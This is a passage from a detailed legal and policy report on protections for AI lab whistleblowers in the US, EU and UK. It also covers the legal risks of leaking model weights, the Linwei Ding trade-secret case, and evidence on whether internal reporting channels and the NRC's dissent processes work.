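Employees would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for some lawsuits, but it provides no route to court for someone who hasn't complained to the department. It adopts the complaint procedure from the airline whistleblower law, which gives people only 90 days to complain. An employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer before complaining might therefore lose the claim.

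An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration. A lab that punished someone for a protected report therefore couldn't use a confidentiality agreement as a defence. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so employees would have to be careful about how they obtained their evidence.

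### What critics of the bill would change

The most detailed criticism comes from Gitau and colleagues, who wrote for two organisations that support the bill, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. They would start by removing the words about a failure to respond appropriately. Those words require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a lab could hold one meeting about the danger and argue that it had responded appropriately. This looks like the bill's most serious flaw, because it weakens protection in the cases where no other law applies.

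Another problem is that American courts disagree about whether back pay includes shares. Self-reported data put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is shares. Suppose an engineer on that pay receives half of it in shares and is out of work for a year. If a court counts only her salary as back pay, doubling it gives her about $557,000, which just replaces what she lost. If the shares count too, she gets about $1.1 million. Shares she expected to receive in later years could be worth far more than either sum. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include shares explicitly. Otherwise staff with the most to lose, such as Daniel Kokotajlo when he left OpenAI, would have to risk a judge excluding them.

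The bill would also leave many external evaluators, the outside bodies that test labs' models, unprotected. It defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, but a researcher at an independent testing organisation is paid by that organisation, if at all. If the researcher told a regulator that a lab had hidden bad test results, the lab could cut off the organisation's access without violating the bill. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues add that the SEC already rewards outsiders who report to it.

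Getting employees to report in the first place is harder. The bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but many employees don't know this and would never test it. Both groups of critics therefore want an AI version of Rule 21F-17. They also point to staff on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these employees stay and work temporarily while a complaint is pending.

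Two further gaps concern which reports are protected. Luskin would have the law protect people who reveal that a company has ignored its own safety procedures, as OpenAI employees did when they told the press about rushed testing of the GPT-4 Omni model. Gitau and colleagues would add reports of breaches of state AI laws, since states have passed more AI laws than Congress has. The current bill wouldn't protect someone who reported that a lab had broken SB 53, unless the conduct also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed.

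The most contested proposal is to protect disclosure to the public. Gitau and colleagues would allow it if official reports had not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The protection would not cover classified information. They call a right to go straight to the public unprecedented in the United States. That is true of most private employment, but federal employees have some protection when they speak to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights.

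Employers can reasonably object to this proposal because an honest employee can be mistaken, and a company can't make a published trade secret confidential again. Still, the proposal would help the insiders who distrust the authorities and might otherwise conclude that only a drastic act would work.

### What became of the federal proposals

None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. In July, more than a year after Grassley introduced S. 1792, the bill was still with the Senate's health and labour committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

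In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress almost always passes that bill. There is no sign that the amendment became law.

The third attempt was part of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft on 4 June that would have suspended some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Its whistleblower section, described in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, offered the same remedies as Grassley's bill, including double back pay, but covered only reports of breaches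 of federal AI law. It did not cover reports of dangers that were still legal, the main gap Grassley had tried to close.

The draft could even have reduced protection. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft's suspension of state laws to affect laws like SB 53 most. If the suspension had also covered SB 53's employee provisions, Californian safety staff would have lost the right to report a catastrophic danger and gained only a right to report breaches of federal law.

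On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was based on part of the draft (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and would permanently override state rules (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). Obernolte may have intended whistleblower protection to come from a separate bill he already sponsored, but there was no guarantee that Congress would pass both.

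U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It doesn't list employee protection among those subjects, so SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive. But if California could no longer enforce its transparency rules, a right to report breaches of them would be of little use.

One of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee to take it up in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists no action after the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in mid-September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November elections,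 and President Trump dismissed the need for regulation. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

In October, Trahan also helped introduce a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any business overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced the bill, which its sponsors timed to the release of a film about Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower. Such a law could help an employee who reports that their lab misled its customers about safety.

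### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive takes effect through national laws, so remedies differ between member states, but all must meet the same minimum. It covers employees, former staff, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders, the self-employed, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. An external evaluator would therefore have a better chance of protection under the directive than under Grassley's bill.

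These people may report breaches of EU law in a range of fields, including product safety, consumer protection and privacy. They may also report breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and may go to an authority without telling the employer first. If the employer then harms them, a court presumes that this was retaliation, and the employer must prove otherwise. An American employee under the "contributing factor" test must first produce some evidence that the report contributed to the harm.

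The directive also protects people who go public, if one of these conditions holds:

- They reported to an authority, with or without telling the employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is usually three months, or six in some cases.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
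- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer or someone may destroy the evidence.

The third condition is close to what a frightened insider at an AI lab might claim. An engineer who had good reason to think the regulator was part of a plot could take evidence of an EU-law breach directly to a newspaper.

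Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. This does much to solve the problem of dangers that aren't illegal, because the AI Act makes risk management a legal duty. Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks to public health, safety, security and fundamental rights. A researcher who sees a lab ignoring such a risk can therefore report a breach of law. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has its own whistleblowing channel. Gitau and colleagues call it the first in the world to specialise in AI.

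The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in 2026, postponing the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a company that ignores one of these duties generally isn't breaking the AI Act, so an employee who reports it may have to rely on another law, such as data protection law. The delay doesn't appear to affect Article 87 or the duties on general models, which matter more to staff at frontier labs.

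The European protections still have large gaps. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national security to the member states, so an insider who objects to a military contract gets little help from either. An employee in San Francisco may also be unable to use a European country's employment law against an American employer, even if the model is sold in Europe.

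### The United Kingdom

British law matters to AI staff mainly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows one of several kinds of wrong, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to anyone's health or safety. The danger needn't be illegal or catastrophic, so a researcher could report an unsafe model without identifying a rule that it breaks.

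Workers can report to their employer or to a regulator on a government list. They can also go to the press, but under stricter conditions. They must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, behave reasonably in the circumstances and not act for personal gain. Usually they must also have reported the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious wrongs.

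Someone who loses a job must show that the disclosure was the main reason. For lesser harm, such as a missed promotion, the disclosure need only have had a significant influence. Compensation has no upper limit, and a contract can't take these rights away. But a worker who commits a crime by making the disclosure loses the protection.

### The laws compared

| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | What the employee must show | Main remedy |
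|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety staff of frontier developers | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The report contributed to the punishment | Court orders, legal fees |
| General labour law (New York) | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | The report led to the punishment | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
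| Sarbanes-Oxley (US) | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Supervisors, federal agencies, Congress | The report contributed to the punishment | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
| Dodd-Frank (US) | People who report to the SEC | Possible securities violations | The SEC | The report led to the punishment | Reinstatement, double back pay |
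| Rule 21F-17 (US) | Anyone with information for the SEC | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Nothing, because the SEC enforces the rule | Penalties against the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, not passed) | Employees, contractors, former staff | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, neglected substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | The report contributed to the punishment | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses |
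| Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act (EU) | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Employer, authorities, and the public under conditions | A report and some harm, after which the employer must disprove retaliation | Set by national law |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Employer, listed regulators, and others under conditions | The report was the main reason for a dismissal, or a significant influence on lesser harm | Compensation without an upper limit |

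## What the law says about taking and publishing a model

Whistleblower laws probably wouldn't protect an insider who published a model's weights, even if the insider was right about the employer's plans. These laws protect people who pass on evidence of a wrong, and weights seldom contain such evidence. The insider would therefore face the ordinary law on trade secrets, computers, contracts and exports. No court appears to have judged anyone for releasing a model on grounds of conscience, so lawyers would have to argue from the statutes and from cases about other leaks.

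### Trade secrets

The weights of a closed model almost certainly count as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue anyone who discloses a secret after agreeing to keep it. The owner needn't prove that the leaker wanted to gain anything. A court can make the leaker pay for the owner's losses and, if the leak was wilful and malicious, up to twice that amount in addition. For a frontier model, the losses could be far more than any employee could pay.

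AI companies increasingly bring trade secret suits against competitors and former staff, partly because other intellectual property laws protect AI poorly, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Apple believes at least 11 more of its former employees kept or used its information when they moved to OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI alleges that a former employee took more than 100 files about an unreleased device and pitched it to Apple, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*.

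Motive matters more in criminal law. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. One of them, theft of trade secrets under Section 1832, carries up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to convert the secret "to the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner thereof", and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. An insider who only wanted to prevent a coup could argue that they didn't intend anyone to benefit economically. According to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, a person without that intent hasn't committed this crime.

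But "anyone" includes strangers, and an insider who hopes a release will let other companies compete with the lab intends those companies to benefit. The usual argument for spreading a model, that it gives others a counterweight, could therefore help the prosecution.

Section 1831, on economic espionage, carries up to 15 years in prison and applies to a person "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit any foreign government". The benefit needn't be economic. An insider who sent weights to a foreign government in the hope of restraining their own would probably be guilty. The law is less clear about publication. Anyone who publishes a leading model can expect foreign intelligence agencies to download it, and a prosecutor could argue that this expectation amounts to knowledge.

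Both sections also punish attempts, conspiracies, and knowingly receiving a stolen secret. If two colleagues agree to leak a model, both may be guilty as soon as one takes a step towards doing it, even if they never release anything.

Section 1832 covers unreleased models. In 2012 an appeals court freed Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied the bank's trading software, partly because the bank used the software only internally and never meant to sell it. Congress amended the section that December to cover secrets related to any product or service "used in or intended for use in" interstate commerce.

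### The immunity for reporting a suspected violation

The 2016 act also protects some people who disclose trade secrets. Under section 1833(b), a person isn't liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret "in confidence to a Federal, State, or local government official", or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same protection as employees. An employer that doesn't tell an employee about the immunity can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a trade secret suit.

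Someone who posts weights online hasn't disclosed them in confidence, and most people who download them won't be officials or lawyers. An insider who wants to help citizens counter the lab's power also has a purpose beyond reporting a violation.

The immunity also has limits for people who disclose only documents. It covers disclosures to American officials, so an engineer who distrusted every authority at home and sent evidence of a plot to a foreign regulator would be taking a legal risk. It doesn't cover disclosures about a plan that is dangerous but lawful. It also doesn't excuse other illegal acts, such as "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

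The wording doesn't prevent an insider from giving a prosecutor the weights in confidence, which could matter if executives had trained a secret loyalty into the model. But investigators can get a warrant for the model, so a tip should usually be enough.

Katyal argues that secrecy around proprietary algorithms is a central obstacle to holding companies accountable. Courts too often deny defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. Katyal sees whistleblower protection as part of the solution. But Section 1833(b) helps only if the insider suspects that someone has broken the law, so a company can still use trade secret law to hide harmful but legal practices.

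### Linwei Ding and other defendants

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of both crimes, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Prosecutors said that in 2022 and 2023 he copied more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train large models (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). In 2023, while still at Google, he founded an AI company in China.

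Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Under section 1832, taking a secret with the required intent is a crime even if the defendant does nothing with it. The jury found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven, according to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026).

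In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. He wrote in the ruling that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

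On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reported an additional fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gave the amount as $2,500. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

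Other engineers have received longer sentences. Chenguang Gong got 46 months for stealing technology that detects missile launches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). A court kept him in custody after prosecutors cited his wealth and ties to Saudi Arabia, but they have not yet proved the accusation or a motive.

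Ding's case suggests that prosecutors would find it harder to convict a defendant who acted from conscience and had no start-up, buyer or job offer. When the judge upheld Ding's theft convictions, he pointed to overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

Despite Ding's short sentence, someone who publishes a model on principle could serve longer than a thief who keeps the files to himself. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)), an argument that someone who had published a frontier model could hardly make. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses. A judge could be lenient because of the leaker's motive, but would start from a much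 higher recommendation.

### Computer misuse and broken promises

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't broken this law. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by opening permitted files for a bad reason.

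An engineer whose job includes working with the weights probably doesn't break the federal act by opening them for a forbidden purpose, but a colleague who enters a restricted folder probably does, even for a good reason. The Court didn't decide whether a written policy is enough to restrict a file or a technical barrier is required. California's computer crime law goes further. It covers people who knowingly access a computer and copy data without permission, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that this can include people with valid logins.

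Lab employees also sign confidentiality agreements. Breaking one isn't a crime, but the company can sue for its losses. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against people who report wrongdoing, provided they take only what they need. Mary Cafasso, who worked for the defence contractor General Dynamics, copied nearly 11 gigabytes of company data while preparing a fraud claim on the government's behalf. In 2011 an appeals court upheld the company's contract claim against her because she had copied far more than the case could justify. Copying a model's full set of weights would be even harder to defend.

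The risks are much greater if the material is classified, for example because the lab adapted the model for an intelligence agency. The Espionage Act has no public interest defence, and most of Joshua Schulte's 40-year sentence was for leaking the CIA's hacking tools.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) introduced an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights to any country if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The control didn't apply to open-weight models, or to closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

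The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally repeal it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the administration should have submitted this decision to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury therefore advised exporters that the rule was still legally in effect. On 19 November 2026 a new Commerce rule formally removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no export control aimed specifically at model weights.

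Some transfers could still be illegal. The Commerce Department has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). More general rules restrict dealings with embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and weapons programmes, and a wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison. An insider who privately sent a model to a blacklisted military laboratory would risk prosecution. The legal position is less clear for someone who posts a model publicly, because export rules mostly exempt published software and technology, and it is uncertain whether a leaker could rely on that exemption.

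### Public interest exceptions in Europe

European law protects people who reveal wrongdoing more than American law does. Under Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, a court must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. The defence covers disclosures to journalists or the public, and the misconduct needn't be illegal. Someone who took documents to a newspaper would have a much better defence under Article 5 than under the American immunity.

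An insider who published weights might well have acted in the public interest but would struggle to show that the release revealed misconduct. A hidden loyalty in the model is the most likely exception, and even then a court could ask why the insider hadn't given the weights only to a few competent examiners. The Whistleblower Directive similarly lifts liability for a disclosure only if the person had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive applies only to civil claims, and each member state has its own criminal law.

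Raphaël Halet's case shows how European judges treat a leaker who acted from conscience. Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of large companies, for which a court there fined him 1,000 euros. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Britain as well as EU countries, ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. It held that the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm to PwC. Judges who weighed a leaked model in the same way would also have to consider what criminals and hostile governments could do with it.

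English judges have long recognised a public interest defence to claims for breach of confidence. In the 1980s two former employees of Lion Laboratories, which made breath-testing machines for the police, gave the press internal memos that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal let the *Daily Express* publish, because inaccurate machines could lead to wrongful convictions. The public needed the memos to judge that danger, but not the means to build a machine, so the same reasoning would help an insider who disclosed a lab's safety records much more than one who disclosed its model.

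English law has no general crime of stealing a trade secret. However, under the National Security Act 2023, a person who discloses one without authorisation in order to benefit a foreign power can face up to 14 years in prison.

### The necessity defence

A defendant who admits breaking the law can sometimes argue that it was necessary to prevent something worse. The federal appeals court that covers California set out four conditions in *United States v. Schoon* (1992), a case about protesters who had disrupted a tax office. Defendants must show that:

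1. They chose the lesser evil.
2. They acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. They reasonably expected their act to prevent it directly.
4. They had no legal alternative.

An insider who published a model would probably fail the third condition, because the organisation would still have its own copy. The fourth would also be hard to meet while the insider could still approach an honest official, lawyer or court. If conspirators controlled every lawful route, the insider might meet the fourth condition but would still have to explain how strangers with the weights would stop them. The Supreme Court has also questioned whether federal judges may recognise a necessity defence that Congress hasn't written into a statute. A jury might acquit out of sympathy, and a later president could grant a pardon, but an insider can't count on either.

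In England, the defence of necessity usually requires a threat of death or serious injury. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, tried to rely on it after giving secret documents to a newspaper. The courts rejected his argument because he couldn't identify a specific, imminent danger that his disclosures would have averted. German law also covers threats to freedom and other legal interests, but only if the person couldn't have averted the danger in another way. A plan to install a dictatorship would be serious enough, but the defendant would have to show that publishing the model was a suitable way to stop it.

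### An engineer with four choices

Suppose an engineer at a private lab believes that its executives plan to use a model to read customers' messages unlawfully. Her job gives her lawful access to the model's weights and to a memo describing the plan, neither of which is classified. The table compares her likely legal position in each place.

| What she does | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
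|---|---|---|---|
| Reports internally | Little legal risk | Little legal risk | Little legal risk |
| Gives the memo to a regulator | Immunity from trade secret claims, if she acts in confidence and solely to report the plan | Protection if she reasonably thinks the memo is necessary to reveal the breach | Strong protection if the regulator is responsible for such matters |
| Gives the memo to a newspaper | No immunity, and a likely contract claim | A good defence under Article 5 | A possible public interest defence |
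| Publishes the weights | Almost certain civil liability and possible prosecution | Article 5 probably doesn't help | The public interest defence probably fails |

If she reports internally, her main risk is retaliation, and statutes may partly protect her from it. She can describe the plan to a manager or company lawyer without taking anything out of the lab.

A report to the regulator is safest if she hands over only the memo and other documents that relate to the plan. The American immunity covers a suspected violation, so she doesn't automatically lose it if the regulator finds that the executives had abandoned the plan.

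Giving the memo to a newspaper has the least predictable result in the United States. The lab could dismiss her and sue for breach of contract. A trade secret claim might fail if the memo contained no technical or commercial information and keeping it secret only spared the executives embarrassment. Prosecutors would struggle to show that she intended anyone to benefit economically. Her position would be weaker if the memo also described how the model worked, but she could reduce that risk by leaving those pages out.

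If she publishes the weights, she can't leave out the valuable part in this way, and she still needs the memo to explain why she published them.

Suppose instead that the plan is a lawful military contract that she considers immoral. She can still object internally, but the American immunity no longer covers a report to the regulator, because she doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In Europe she could argue that the contract was misconduct despite being legal, but a court might well regard it as a political choice for the elected government.

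## What evidence there is that reporting channels work

Formal reporting channels get some people to speak up and probably help organisations fix some problems, but there is no good evidence that they prevent leaks. The subject is hard to study because outsiders seldom hear about complaints that organisations resolve quietly or employees who say nothing. The best evidence comes from publicly known whistleblowers, company hotlines, and three American agencies that have let staff dissent formally for decades.

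### What known whistleblowers did first

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields for each case about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed. They gave a range where the sources left some cases unclear.

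Half of these whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, and the others went straight to an outsider. By their last report, at least 83 per cent were talking to outsiders. So at least ten of the fifteen who started inside later went outside.

At least 87 per cent of the 30 insiders had a moral motive, though at least a third also bore a grudge. Money played a part for 27 per cent. These figures provide little evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker base their recommendation of rewards mainly on experiments, economic theory and the record of existing programmes.

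Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly. At least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on their report, which suggests that a channel has to convince staff it will lead to action as well as protect them.

In all 30 cases the whistleblower got through to somebody, and all 30 are well known. Beri and Baker acknowledge both limits. Suppose a company receives 1,000 internal complaints and resolves 950, and ten of the other 50 complainants go to the press. A researcher who studied only those ten would find that internal reporting had failed every time. The sample can therefore show what people do when a channel fails them, but not how often channels fail. It may also exaggerate retaliation, since journalists are more likely to write about people whose employers treated them badly.

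Less famous whistleblowers behave in much the same way. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the US government and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) found that only half of the people who filed such suits had reported internally first. Whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Staff seem to have a fair idea of whether their employer will take a report seriously.

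### Nearly two million hotline reports

Listed American companies have had to offer an internal reporting system since 2002. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used records of nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 of these companies, obtained from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. It found that companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

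CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarises an earlier version of the study. It reports that when use of the system was one standard deviation higher, companies had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, although a badly run company should produce more of both. They think reports give managers a chance to deal with problems before they grow. That is plausible, but good management could also explain the result. The companies that used their reporting systems most tended to be older and more profitable, while those with weak governance used theirs less. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but they can hardly measure whether managers are decent people. Decent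 managers would encourage staff to complain, and would also get their company sued less often even if nobody read the complaints.

Fewer lawsuits don't necessarily mean less wrongdoing, because a manager who hears of a problem early can fix it or pay the complainant to keep quiet.

Most of the reports had little to do with the concerns of AI insiders. About 55 per cent concerned personnel issues such as harassment and discrimination, and 8 per cent concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7 per cent were about accounting, the reason Congress had required the systems. A hotline that handles harassment complaints well may be of little use to an engineer who thinks the chief executive is planning something terrible.

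### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has published more about its dissent channels than either of the other two agencies. Staff who disagree with a draft can formally refuse to concur. Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion" against it. The directive issued by the NRC (2023) sets out the steps:

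1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally with managers.
2. If that fails, the employee files a written opinion. A programme manager checks that it qualifies and may attempt a quick settlement.
3. A panel of NRC experts who had no part in the disputed decision examines the opinion.
4. A senior official decides and explains the decision to the employee. The 2023 target for reaching this point was 135 business days.
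5. The employee can appeal to the executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The target for an appeal was 77 business days.

The two targets add up to about ten months. Contractors can file an opinion but can't appeal. Using the process doesn't affect an employee's right to go to the inspector general or Congress.

Few NRC staff file differing views. In a 2014 assessment, the NRC counted 28 opinions since 2004, and staff now use the two processes about ten times a year or less. Low use could mean that informal talks settle most disagreements or that people are afraid to file. For this reason, an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), concluded that the number of filings doesn't measure how well the processes work.

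The clearest success was slow and partial. From 1991 Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argued that the agency was underestimating the danger from cracked steam generator tubes. A decade later an advisory panel agreed that several of his points deserved more work, and the NRC added them to its research plans. In 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that some cases went unresolved for years.

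Michael Peck had less success. He had been the NRC's lead inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, and according to New Times he filed an opinion on 19 July 2013 about a newly discovered fault nearby. He wanted the agency to shut both reactors until it could establish that they would survive an earthquake. A panel ruled against him. Blood (2014), in *Regulators reject call for nuke plant shutdown*, reported that the executive director had also rejected the recommendation, having found no immediate or significant safety concern. Peck wrote in his *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (2014) that the agency had "carefully considered" what he recommended, although the process took almost 14 months.

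People who have used the two processes disagree about how the NRC treated them. In 2014 the agency surveyed the 12 people who had submitted differing opinions and still worked there. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey left out those who had quit, who may have been the unhappiest. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a separate survey of people who had refused to concur with a draft. Three quarters said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, and only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views.

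Fear of reprisal has persisted through several reforms. After the inspector general reported a strong belief among staff that filing would harm their careers, a review panel told the NRC (2002) to add an appeal and a 120-day limit, and to take steps against fear of retaliation. An internal study of reprisal, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that 77 per cent of staff thought it safe to speak up in 2015, up from 45 per cent in 1998, but the figure had barely moved since 2009. About 15 per cent said in 2015 that they wouldn't use the formal processes, and 82 per cent of those gave fear of the consequences as the reason.

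The extent of actual retaliation is less clear. In 2010 the inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower ratings just after refusing to concur, but couldn't show that the refusals caused the lower ratings. According to Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, the study found perhaps five reports of reprisal in three years. That is a small number for an agency of about 3,000 people, but a larger one relative to the handful who file a formal dissent each year.

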